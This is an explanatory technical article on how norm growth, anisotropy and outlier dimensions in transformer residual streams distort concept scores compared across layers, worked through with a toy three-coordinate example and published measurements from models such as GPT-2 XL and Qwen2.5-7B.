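# Norm growth, anisotropy and outlier dimensions as confounds when concept scores are compared across transformer layers

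## What a layer-by-layer concept score measures

A concept score measures how far a language model's internal state lies along a direction that represents a concept, such as positive sentiment, credibility or the word "aquarium". A language model processes text in a sequence of steps called layers, typically a few dozen, and researchers often compute the score after each one. The resulting curve, from the first layer to the last, is the concept's layer profile. A rise in the curve does not necessarily mean that the concept forms in those layers, or a peak that the model represents it most strongly there.

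Three properties of the model's internal states can also raise or lower a score from layer to layer, even when nothing about the concept changes. The states are vectors, and they tend to get longer from early layers to late ones (norm growth). States from unrelated texts point in similar directions (anisotropy), which researchers measure by the average cosine of the angle between such states. A few coordinates take values that are far larger or far more variable than the rest (outlier dimensions).

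### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector for each token position, with a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is its entry in a learned lookup table. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at other positions, and adds it to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total of the embedding and all updates so far the residual stream. An activation, written h below, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

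Because layers only add to the stream, each layer's contribution stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this. They also point out that the stream's coordinates have no special standing in principle, because the model would behave exactly the same if someone rotated the whole space along with every matrix that interacts with it. This is why researchers look for concepts in directions and don't expect to find one concept per coordinate. The argument sets aside normalization, however, and the outlier dimensions in trained models suggest that some coordinates end up special anyway.

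### What a block does with an activation

Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Both work better on inputs of a predictable scale, so the model normalizes activations before or after it uses them. Two formulas are common:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − m) / √(σ² + ε) + b

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

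Here m and σ² are the mean and variance of the d coordinates of this one activation, g and b are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Under either formula, if you multiply h by ten, the output stays practically the same. (The m in LayerNorm is a single number, an average over the coordinates of one activation. It is easy to confuse with the layer's average activation, a whole vector averaged over many texts, which plays a large part below.)

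In a pre-norm transformer, the block normalizes a copy of the activation, computes on the copy, and adds the result to the original:

h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

The original transformer and BERT, an early Google model, add each block's output to the stream and then normalize the sum, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes. This order, called post-norm, resets the scale of the stream after every block. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern models have moved to other arrangements, with pre-norm prevalent. Pre-norm normalizes the input to each block but never rescales the stream itself, so the blocks' outputs accumulate. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) gives this accumulation as the reason such a model normalizes once more just before it makes its prediction.

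How fast the pile grows depends on the arrangement. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked the variance of activations in models that they trained themselves. Under post-norm it stayed roughly constant with depth. Under pre-norm it grew linearly at the start of training and exponentially once training was under way. A third design, which they named Peri-LN and which Gemma 2 (from Google) and OLMo 2 (an openly documented model) use, also normalizes the output of each block before adding it. Every block then adds about the same amount β₀ of variance,

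Var(h_next) ≈ Var(h) + β₀,

and growth comes out close to linear. So a layer profile from Gemma 2 and one from Llama 3, Meta's pre-norm model, can have different slopes for reasons of plumbing alone.

### Where the concept vector comes from

The usual recipe for a concept vector is a difference of means. You collect texts that exhibit the concept (the set D₊) and texts that don't (D₋), run both through the model, and subtract one average activation from the other:

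v = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D₋

Subtracting activations for examples without the concept from activations for examples with it cancels whatever the two sets have in common, and the remainder should point from "concept absent" to "concept present". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses two versions of this in Llama 3.1 8B, where activations have 4,096 coordinates. The first uses 20 positive and 20 negative examples per concept. The second, for concrete nouns such as "dust" or "trumpets", subtracts the average activation over 50 unrelated words from the activation for a prompt with that one word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* builds its vectors the second way, then tracks the cosine between activations and vector across layers and models. When no matched negative set exists, people often subtract the average over the entire dataset, a heuristic that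 *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes as a way to reduce the influence of general model biases.

The cancellation only covers what the sets share. If the positive texts are also more formal or longer, some formality or length ends up in v. It's hard to tell how bad this is from the vector alone, but some published numbers suggest that concept vectors are far from independent of one another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, in 5,376 dimensions. The cosines between pairs of vectors averaged 0.032, but their standard deviation was 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in that many dimensions. Some of the overlap is surely legitimate, because 450 of the concepts came from 20 semantic categories and related words ought to have related vectors. Even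 so, a score on one vector generally responds to a good deal besides the concept it is named after.

The same vectors had an average length of 4,664, give or take 982. A difference of means has both a direction and a length, and the length reflects how far apart the two averages are at that layer. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), which computes one such vector per layer for self-reflection, keeps both. Other papers, such as *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), rescale every vector to length 1. That paper uses the vectors for steering, which means adding them to activations to change what the model writes, and with unit vectors a single coefficient sets the size of the addition. Whether the vectors are rescaled also matters when they are used for scoring.

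### The raw score, in a model with three coordinates

The projection score of an activation is its dot product with the concept vector:

s = v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

The score is "raw" when nobody has subtracted anything from the activation beforehand or divided anything out.

This example uses a toy model whose activations have three coordinates, and compares one early layer with one late layer. The concept vector at both layers is v = (0.8, 0, 0.6), which has length 1. At the early layer, the average activation over many texts, μ, is (0, 0, 1), and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5. At the late layer, μ is (0, 0, 50), and the coordinates have standard deviations of 5, 5 and 20. A text that carries the concept has activation μ + (1, 0, 0) at the early layer and μ + (5, 0, 0) at the late layer. A neutral text has activation μ at each layer.

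| Layer and text | Activation | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Early, neutral | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Early, with concept | (1, 0, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| Late, neutral | (0, 0, 50) | 30 |
| Late, with concept | (5, 0, 50) | 4 + 30 = 34 |

The neutral text contains none of the concept, yet its score at the late layer is more than twenty times that of the concept-bearing text at the early layer.

The concept shifts only the first coordinate, so a perfect difference of means would give (1, 0, 0), and the third coordinate would not affect the score. The 0.6 represents the unrelated differences that real concept vectors pick up because they are estimated from finite, imperfectly matched sets of texts. These differences can easily enter through a large, highly variable coordinate. The example exaggerates their size so that the effects are visible in round numbers.

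### Two ways to take the score apart

By the geometry of the dot product, the score is a product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors:

s = |v| |h| cos θ

Norm growth increases |h|, the length of the activation. The two neutral activations in the example point in the same direction, with a cosine of 0.6 to the concept vector, but one is fifty times as long as the other, so its score is fifty times as high. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write out the same factorization for averages over sets of texts. When they compare the average projection of concept texts with that of neutral texts, each activation's length enters as a weight, so the ratio of the two averages depends on the lengths as well as the angles.

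Length belongs in a concept score if it is part of how the model represents the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested something close to this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For each they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict whether the concept is present, on raw activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on length alone. The probes on scaled activations did about as well as those on raw activations, while the probes on length alone did little better than chance. Length did affect fluency, since strong steering at a fixed length damaged it and a modest increase in length repaired part of the damage. But length seems to carry almost no information about these concepts, and I would guess the same is true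 of most concepts that researchers define by contrasting two sets of sentences.

There is a further reason to be wary of length. The next block in a pre-norm model works on the normalized copy, in which the length is gone. With gains g of 1, RMSNorm turns the early concept-bearing activation (1, 0, 1) into roughly (1.22, 0, 1.22), and the late one, (5, 0, 50), into (0.17, 0, 1.72). The raw score rose from 1.4 to 34 between the two layers, yet the coordinate that the concept actually shifts reaches the next block at a seventh of its earlier size. (Learned gains can make up for some of that.)

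The other decomposition splits the activation into the layer's average and the text's departure from it:

s = v·μ + v·(h − μ)

The first term is the mean offset, which is the same for every text at that layer. If activations are anisotropic, so that those from unrelated texts all point in similar directions, their average is long compared with the differences between them. Any overlap between v and that average then adds a large amount to every text's score, whatever its content. In the example, the offset is 0.6 at the early layer and 30 at the late one, while the terms that depend on the text are 0.8 and 4. The offset therefore makes up 43 percent of the concept text's early score and 88 percent of its late score.

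Outlier dimensions can affect any of these terms, depending on what makes the coordinate an outlier. A large mean changes the offset. A large variance adds scatter to v·(h − μ). At the late layer, a change of one standard deviation in the third coordinate moves the score by 0.6 × 20 = 12, three times as much as the concept does. Either kind of outlier also lengthens h. Massive activations, which are extreme values at one coordinate and one token, often the first token of the text, can behave differently. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that they stay roughly constant across inputs, so they may dominate an activation's length but contribute little to the variation between texts.

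### What the score has to withstand

How much of this matters depends on what a researcher compares with what.

Comparing two texts at one layer causes the fewest problems. Both scores contain the same offset, so it cancels in their difference, which grows from 0.8 at the early layer to 4 at the late one. The offset doesn't cancel in the ratio of the concept text's score to the neutral text's, which falls from 2.3 to 1.13. The concept therefore appears to strengthen fivefold with depth when measured by differences, but to fade when measured by ratios. Scores also vary among texts of the same kind. If individual texts are normally distributed around the values in the table, with the standard deviations given above and no correlation between coordinates, a random concept-bearing text outscores a random neutral one 87 percent of the time at the early layer and 59 percent at the late layer, even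 though the raw scores are much higher at the late layer. Vector length can also vary between texts. Aparin and Gaintseva found it fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much less so in most layers of Gemma.

When one fixed vector is used at several layers, the offset no longer cancels. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses this design. It sums the differences between what the layers added for matched literal and metaphorical texts, scales the total to length 1, and scores the activation at every layer against that vector. The design is useful because the stream is a running sum, so the change in score from one layer to the next is exactly the projection onto the vector of what the layer added. But much of what a layer adds may be the same for all texts. In the example, the concept text's score rises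 by 32.6 between the two layers, and the neutral text's rises by 29.4.

A fixed vector also has to mean the same thing at every depth. In the metaphor study, researchers left out one pair at a time, recomputed the vector from the others, and found that it still separated the left-out pair with the correct sign. This is good evidence that the vector generalizes to new pairs, but it doesn't show that the vector picks out the same distinction at layer 3 as at layer 30, because the vector comes from a sum over all layers. If the model moves a concept to a new direction halfway through its layers, the profile for the old direction falls even though the concept is still there. The logit lens, an older technique, avoids part of this difficulty by using a fixed space with a known meaning. It multiplies each layer's activation by the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn activations into next-token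 predictions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) observes that this suits concepts with an obvious word for them better than concepts like credibility or refusal.

Henry's own method computes a new difference of means at each layer, so the vector can change direction along with the concept, but scores at different layers are then measured against different vectors. If the vectors keep their natural lengths, growth can enter the score twice, through |h| and through |v|. If the example's vector has length 1 at the early layer and 5 at the late one, growing in proportion to the concept's shift, the late scores become 170 with the concept and 150 without it. Unit vectors remove the growth in |v| but not the growth in |h|. The offset v·μ also varies less predictably than with a fixed vector, since both the vector and the average can change direction.

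Henry tracks the distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes, rather than raw projections. He argues that raw distance misleads when the spread differs between layers. Across 35 models and seven concepts, the profiles often had more than one peak. He also concedes that a few outlier dimensions dominate the spread he divides by, so equal values at two layers need not mean that the concept is equally easy to read off at both. The work is an independent researcher's preprint, and its second version retracts some claims of the first.

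Two models share no coordinates. Their activations may differ in dimension, and even where the dimensions match, the rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues means that a vector from one model has no particular meaning in the other, so each model needs its own vector. The score's units are also arbitrary. Multiplying a pre-norm model's embeddings and the output of every block by ten doesn't change its behavior, because each block normalizes its input and so computes the same thing as before (leaving aside the tiny ε), and the final normalization removes the factor of ten before the prediction. Yet every raw score on a unit vector becomes ten times as large.

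A difference in raw scores between two models therefore can't be interpreted without a common unit. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) defines one for steering. It computes concept vectors separately for each model checkpoint and layer, and sets steering strength relative to the median length of that checkpoint's activations at that layer, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical token's activation. The same unit would put the example's two layers on a common scale of length, but it wouldn't remove the offset, so the neutral text would still score 0.6 at both.

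## How activation length grows with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length (Euclidean norm) of activations grows by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. This nearly constant rate compounds to a factor of 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9 over the 36 layers. The growth is much the same at all ordinary token positions. The measurement used a few dozen short texts, most of which GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2 XL's training data.

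The activation at the first position becomes far longer than the others within a few layers, stays long through the middle of the model and shrinks again near the end. Massive activations, covered in their own section, cause these extremes. Padding positions, which hold filler tokens, behave similarly. An average over all positions can mainly reflect the first one, so researchers usually leave that token out.

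Growth rates vary between models. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the standard deviation of the activation coordinates rises from about 2 to nearly 16, and it rises faster with depth. This standard deviation is proportional to activation length when the coordinates average zero. In some EleutherAI models, activations get shorter in the later layers. Transformer activations therefore tend to grow but don't always do so, and correcting for growth requires measuring it in the model being studied.

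### What one layer's output does to the length

Let u be everything that one layer adds to an activation h, from its attention block and its multilayer perceptron together. Expanding the square gives

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2 h·u + |u|²

Write r for the ratio |u|/|h| and c for the cosine of the angle between u and h. The length then grows by the factor

|h + u| / |h| = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

If the output is orthogonal to the activation, c is 0 and the factor is √(1 + r²). If the output points in the same direction as the activation, c is 1 and the factor is 1 + r. The angle matters a lot when the output is short. An output 30 percent as long as the activation lengthens it by 30 percent if the two are aligned, but by only 4.4 percent if they are orthogonal. The activation gets shorter only if c is below −r/2, which requires the output to point partly against the activation.

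GPT-2 XL lies between the two cases. With block outputs of their actual size, activations would grow by far less than 4.5 percent if the outputs were uncorrelated with the activations, and by much more if they were perfectly aligned. Some alignment is expected because each block computes its output from the activation.

The shape of the curve over many layers depends on how r changes with depth. Suppose the activation starts with length 1 and every layer adds an output of length 1. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work through the case where each output is orthogonal to the activation. The squared length then grows by 1 per layer, so the length after l layers is √(1 + l). If each output were aligned with the activation, the length would be 1 + l. After 36 layers, the lengths are about 6.1 and 37. Neither curve is exponential,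 because an output of fixed length adds a smaller fraction to the total at each layer. Steady exponential growth requires outputs that lengthen in proportion to the activation. Kim and colleagues found that variance grows almost linearly under Peri-LN, which corresponds to the orthogonal case, so the length in such a model should grow roughly as the square root of depth.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes exponential growth to outputs that are approximately aligned with the activation, but gives the growth factor as √(1 + r²), which applies to orthogonal outputs. It also reports that the average activation length in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers. The numbers may come from one of the 32-layer Llama models in the same study, but the plot meant to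 show this trend uses the distance of activations from their layer's center instead of their length. A hundredfold rise is possible, but it shouldn't serve as a reference value for any of these models because it is unclear which one it describes.

Figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, are easier to use. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of 410.8 at layer 27 and 285.2 at layer 28, for the last token of 20 prompts. The strengths used in its steering experiments imply lengths of about 213 at layer 24 and 323 at layer 26. Length therefore grows by about 23 percent per layer from layer 24 to 26 and 27 percent from layer 26 to 27, five or six times the rate in GPT-2 XL. The fiftyfold growth in the three-coordinate example would take 19 layers at 23 percent per layer, compared with 89 at GPT-2 XL's 4.5 percent.

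The drop in activation length from 411 to 285 at layer 28 is odd, because the last layer would have to add a vector at least 126 long that points in almost the opposite direction. This is possible, but the software may also be the cause. Some widely used libraries return the last layer's activation after the model's final normalization and the earlier ones unnormalized, which alone can cause an abrupt change in length at the last layer.

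### Why later layers add longer outputs

Exponential growth is surprising in a pre-norm model because normalization removes the activation's length from each block's input. Yet the block outputs in GPT-2 XL grow at about the same rate as the activations. Later layers may have larger weights, which turn an input of standard size into a longer output. Alternatively, some property that survives normalization may make the outputs longer. This could be the number of features that an activation combines. A vector with two features may activate more neurons in the perceptron than an equally long vector with one, and so produce a longer output.

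Two tests favor larger weights as the cause of the growth. If they are the cause, the growth should appear in the weights themselves, or in the outputs when every layer receives the same inputs. The test for attention uses the product of the value and output matrices in each of the layer's 25 heads, because this product determines what a head adds for a given attention pattern. The product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures how much the matrix lengthens a random vector on average) rises with depth at roughly the same rate as the real attention outputs. The test for the perceptrons uses random input vectors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs grow at the expected 4.5 percent per layer from layer 30 to layer 43.

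This argument has two weaknesses. First, the random vectors are a poor substitute for real activations. In the attention blocks they produce outputs about five times too long, and in the perceptrons they activate about four times as many neurons as real inputs do. Second, no single weight matrix in the perceptrons grows at the expected rate. The share of active neurons does grow there, from layer 5 to about layer 20.

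One proposal for why training produces such weights is that overshadowing old information is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector w from the stream, a layer has to add −w, but the normalized copy it receives doesn't contain the length of w. If every layer adds slightly longer outputs than the one before, older contributions shrink relative to the total without being removed. At 4.5 percent growth per layer, a vector's share of the total length falls to about a fifth after 36 layers.

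One experiment fits this picture. When each block in GPT-2 XL can read only the outputs of the most recent k layers, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, starts near 9 for very small k and falls toward its normal 3.1 as k increases. Most of the improvement comes between k = 10 and k = 25, so outputs older than that seem to matter little. (The result somewhat understates the role of old outputs. With k = 25, the first 25 layers lose nothing at all.)

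Overshadowing also doesn't easily explain some of the facts. The EleutherAI models whose activations shrink must be canceling something, perhaps because they have learned to predict the scale that normalization removed. This is easy at the first position, since that token can't attend to any other and its activation is the same every time. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, should also discourage exponentially growing weights, yet activations in Meta's OPT models grew in the same way with a substantial penalty of 0.1. Training often exempts the learned gains of the normalization from this penalty, so those gains could produce the growth, but nobody has shown that they do.

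Figliolia and Millidge of Zyphra draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same architecture, arguing that norm growth suppresses the later layers. Weight decay discourages the long outputs needed to change an already long activation. A layer also can't adjust its output to an activation's length, because the normalized copy it reads doesn't preserve that length. It can only tune its output to the average token, so it changes long activations too little and short ones too much. As evidence, they add up the angles by which successive layers rotate the activation. In their standard models, this total levels off as the models get deeper, which suggests that r falls with depth.

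In GPT-2 XL, r seems to stay roughly constant over most of the layers. Both accounts may be right about different models, since Figliolia and Millidge studied small, recent mixture-of-experts transformers (in which each token uses only some of the perceptrons). Neither account should be assumed to hold for all transformers.

### Designs that change the growth

If norm growth comes from the way layers add to the stream, normalizing each block's output, as Peri-LN does, should change it. This only partly constrains the output's size, because training can enlarge the learned gains that follow the normalization. Figliolia and Millidge point out that these gains are usually exempt from weight decay, so later layers can add much longer vectors. They say that models with normalization on both sides of the block also have this problem. The near-linear growth that Kim and colleagues describe therefore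 holds only as long as the gains stay similar across layers.

Their own design, NAG (for norm-agnostic), stores the activation's direction and length separately. They first tried multiplying each layer's output by the current length, so that its relative effect would be the same at any scale, but training became unstable. Early in training the outputs point largely in the same direction as the inputs, which is the aligned case of the formula above, so each layer multiplied the length by more than one and the growth compounded.

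The final version takes out the part of the output that is parallel to the activation and rescales the remainder to a standard length. Two learned factors then set its size: α, a number for each layer, and m, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. The activation's length grows by exactly

√(1 + α²m²)

per update. Figliolia and Millidge start training with α = 1/√l at layer l, which reproduces the square-root curve, and let the model adjust it from there.

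They compared NAG with ordinary models at five depths from 18 to 40 layers. Each model had 900 million parameters, used 150 million of them per token, and was trained on 50 billion tokens. NAG had lower training loss at every depth, with a larger advantage in the deeper models. At 18 layers, NAG's activations were about 1/120 as long as the ordinary model's. These are one company's results at small scale, but such a large difference between two models with the same depth and data illustrates that the size of a raw score is weak evidence about a concept.

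A model with little norm growth can still have a large mean offset relative to the differences between texts. When Figliolia and Millidge rescaled all activations to the same length, those in NAG clustered more tightly around a common direction with depth, while the ordinary models showed no such pronounced trend.

### How growth enters the score

If activations lengthen by a factor of g per layer and nothing else changes, the cosine between the activation h and the concept vector v stays constant, and a sensible measure of the concept should give the same score at every layer. But the raw score s = |v| |h| cos θ, with |v| = 1, grows by a factor of g per layer because |h| does. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, the raw score rises 4.9-fold between layers 5 and 41.

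With a difference of means at its natural length, the score grows faster. If every activation at a layer is g times as long as at the layer before, so are the two class averages, and so is the difference between them. Both factors in the dot product have grown:

(g v)·(g h) = g² (v·h)

If activation length grows by a factor of g = 1.045 per layer, the score grows by g² ≈ 1.092, or 9.2 percent per layer. Over 36 layers the score rises by a factor of about 24. On a logarithmic plot the profile is a straight line with twice the slope of the length curve, a pattern worth checking for when a published profile rises smoothly to the last layer. Subtracting a neutral text's score doesn't remove this growth, because both scores grow by g² per layer and so does their difference.

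The calculation assumes that the concept's contribution grows in proportion to the rest of the activation. If one layer instead writes the concept into the stream and no later layer changes it, the gap between texts with and without the concept, projected onto a fixed vector, stays constant with depth. Divided by the activation's length, the same gap falls to a fifth of its initial value over 36 layers of GPT-2 XL. Either measure can be appropriate. The undivided gap shows that the contribution is still in the stream, while the divided gap is closer to what the next block receives.

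### A profile from Qwen2.5, with and without the growth

We can see how much of a real profile comes from length in the study by Vo and colleagues. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the "teacher", to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "base", on the sequences. This first student produced the numbers for the next student, and the process continued for ten generations in three separate chains. The last student in all three chains still preferred owls, though less strongly, even though no student had trained on text about owls.

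To follow the preference inside the models, they needed a concept vector at each of the 28 layers. They ran a teacher and the base on the same 20 prompts, each of which asks for a choice of animal, and averaged the difference between the two activations at the last token. The vector for one chain is the sum of these differences for the other two chains' teachers, scaled to length 1, so a chain never helps to build the vector that scores it. The score of a model is

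s = v·(h_model − h_base)

where both activations come from the same prompt, taken from a separate set of 20.

This is a displacement, the distance that training has moved the activation along v. It differs from a raw score because the base model scores zero at every layer by definition, which cancels any offset the two models share, and because v has length 1, so it adds no growth of its own. The displacement may still get longer with depth simply because all activations do.

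The average displacement rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, almost 700-fold, and then drops to 108.4 at layer 28. Vo and colleagues attribute most of the rise to norm growth and also give the displacement as a fraction of each layer's average activation length. That fraction is 19 percent at layer 8, 33 percent at layer 14, and 42 percent at both layer 16 and layer 24. The owl preference therefore grows until about the middle of the model and then holds steady. The raw displacements alone would make it look as if the preference grew through nearly the whole model and faded at the end.

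Dividing the published displacements by the published activation lengths also removes the drop at the last layer. The ratio is 0.38 at both layer 27 (156.2 / 410.8) and layer 28 (108.4 / 285.2). Whatever shortened the last layer's activations shortened the displacement by the same proportion.

The individual teachers' displacements have lengths of about 11 to 12 at layer 8, 48 to 50 at layer 16 and 158 to 170 at layer 24. They more than triple between layers 16 and 24 but remain the same fraction of the activation's length. Each displacement also points in nearly the same direction as the shared vector (a cosine of at least 0.92), so the shared vectors would have tripled too without rescaling. Scores would then have risen about 11-fold between those layers, even though the preference didn't change relative to the rest of the activation.

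The same measure gives a different result in the three-coordinate example. With the neutral text in place of the base model, the displacement along v is 0.8 at the early layer and 4 at the late one. The neutral activations have lengths 1 and 50, so the fraction falls tenfold, from 0.8 to 0.08, even though the displacement rises fivefold. In Qwen both rose through the first half of the model, so length can't account for all of the rise there. Norm growth explains most of the Qwen profile, but one has to measure it to find out how much.

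Comparing two models at the same layer also removes the effect of length, because the layer's length cancels in the ratio. After ten generations, the students' displacement is 47 percent of their teachers' at layer 8, 58 percent at layer 16 and 57.5 percent at layer 24, although the teachers' displacement differs fourteenfold between layers 8 and 24. Ratios of raw scores were misleading in the example because both scores contained the offset, but these displacements contain no offset.

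Two layers can have the same fraction but different effects on behavior. Vo and colleagues added the teachers' average direction to the base model's activations one layer at a time, scaled to 93 percent of that layer's typical activation length. The model mentioned owls in 72 percent of its answers when the direction was added at layer 24, but in at most 2 percent when it was added at layer 16, even though the fraction is 0.42 at both layers. The fraction also may not measure owls specifically, because a decoy direction built without any contrast between concepts gave positive scores too.

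### How much lengths vary within one layer

Norm growth distorts comparisons between layers. It has little effect on comparisons between texts at the same layer when the activations there have nearly the same length, as they often do. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that the standard deviation of these lengths is 2.3 to 3.6 percent of their average in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

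Much of this is due to high dimension. The squared length is a sum of thousands of squared coordinates, and in a sum that large the random variations mostly cancel. For d independent coordinates with similar normal distributions, the expected relative spread of the length is about 1/√(2d), or 1.1 percent when d is 4,096. The spreads in the seven models are two to three times as wide, which is unsurprising because real coordinates are neither independent nor alike. They still narrow with dimension at about the predicted rate.

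However, the measurement used only 40 prompts per model, all close variants of one another. They asked simple questions with prescribed one-word answers and ended in the same instruction, and only the last token was measured. Lengths probably vary more across texts that differ in topic, style and final word. Gemma is some evidence of this, because its lengths look as uniform as the other models' on these prompts (3.6 percent in the 2-billion-parameter version and 2.7 percent in the 27-billion one), but Aparin and Gaintseva did not find this for Gemma on their datasets. The spread is wider still between token positions, especially if the first token is included.

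Even a 3 percent spread in length can matter when the offset is large, because a change in length scales the whole score, including the offset, which does not depend on the text. At the example's late layer, the neutral text has activation (0, 0, 50) and score 30. If its length changes by 3 percent while its direction stays the same, the score moves by 0.9, almost a quarter of the 4 points that the concept adds. At the early layer, the same 3 percent change moves the score by 0.018, while the concept adds 0.8.

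## The direction that all activations share, and the offset it adds to a score

In most transformers, activations from unrelated texts point in similar directions. If they pointed in all directions equally often, the cosine between two random activations from the same layer would average zero. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) sampled random words from different sentences and found an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2, and nearly 1 in its last layer.

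Ethayarajh needed this average as a baseline for a different question, namely how much the activation for a word changes with its context. Suppose two occurrences of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, context hardly matters to the model's representation of "dog". If random words average 0.99, the two dogs are less alike than two unrelated words, so context matters a great deal. The baseline has since become the usual measure of anisotropy:

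A = average of cos(h, h′) over random pairs of tokens

### From the average cosine to the layer's mean

The average cosine is closely related to the length of the layer's average activation μ. If h and h′ are independent, the average of h·h′ is μ·μ, or |μ|². If all activations also have about the same length, the cosine is the dot product divided by the squared length, so

A ≈ |μ|² / (average of |h|²) = |μ|² / (|μ|² + V)

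where V is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The square root of A then estimates the length of the mean relative to a typical activation. At A = 0.6, the mean is 77 percent as long as a typical activation.

In the three-coordinate example, μ has length 1 at the early layer and V is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the formula gives 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57. At the late layer, μ has length 50 and V is 25 + 25 + 400 = 450, so the formula gives 2,500/2,950 ≈ 0.85. For normally distributed activations, the true average cosines are about 0.59 and 0.94. The formula is too low at the late layer because most of the variance lies along the mean. Variance in that direction changes the lengths of activations without turning them, which breaks the formula's assumption that the lengths are similar.

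If you scale every activation to length 1 and average the results, the squared length of that average exactly equals A after a small correction for pairing each activation with itself. Measuring anisotropy this way takes little compute because you don't have to form pairs.

### A mean far from zero and unequal variance

"Anisotropy" can mean that a cloud of activations is off-center, with a mean far from the origin, or that it is stretched, with much more variance in some directions than in others. If the cloud is symmetric around the origin, the average cosine between activations is zero however stretched it is, because every activation is as likely as its opposite.

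Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, measure the stretching. They subtract the mean from all activations at a layer, compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the resulting matrix, and report

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

This is the share of the variance that lies along the single most variable direction. In the three-coordinate example, it is 1/3 at the early layer, the smallest possible value in three dimensions, and 400/450 ≈ 0.89 at the late one. The early layer's activations are therefore off-center but vary equally in every direction. Without subtracting the mean, the same formula gives 0.71 and 0.98, because it counts the mean as variation. A published anisotropy score is hard to interpret unless you know whether the data were centered first.

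An off-center cloud of activations adds an offset to a concept score, while a stretched cloud adds scatter if the concept vector overlaps with a highly variable direction. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, make the same distinction for single coordinates: a large, nearly constant coordinate pushes all cosines toward 1 without affecting the differences between them, while a coordinate with mean zero and huge variance largely determines those differences without making the space look anisotropic. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, but reducing the scatter requires rescaling the directions.

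### How large the offset is

The mean offset v·μ is the average score of all texts at a layer, because the average of v·h is v times the average of h. It can also be written as

v·μ = |v| |μ| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the concept vector and the mean. A high A guarantees a long mean relative to the activations, but the offset also depends on this angle.

For a random unit vector in d dimensions, cos φ has mean 0 and variance 1/d. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to judge how unusual a cosine is. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, so if the mean activation has length 100, a random unit vector typically has an offset of about 1.6 in either direction. A concept vector with a cosine of 0.1 to the mean activation has an offset of 10. That cosine is more than six standard deviations from zero,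 so it would almost never arise by chance.

An offset of 10 can be large compared with the spread of scores between texts. If A is 0.5, the total variance V equals |μ|², which is 10,000. Averaged over 4,096 dimensions, that is about 2.4 per direction, or a standard deviation of about 1.6. Along an average direction, the offset would therefore be more than six times the standard deviation, and practically every text would get a positive score. Concept vectors probably lie along directions with more variance than average, which would make the ratio smaller.

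### Why a difference of means does not remove it

A difference of means seems safe from this problem, since the mean cancels when you subtract one average activation from the other. Write the two averages as μ + a and μ + b. Then

v = (μ + a) − (μ + b) = a − b

and μ is gone from the vector. But it is still in the activation. The raw score of a text is v·h, and h contains μ in full, so the score contains (a − b)·μ. That term vanishes only if the difference between the two sets happens to be orthogonal to the mean.

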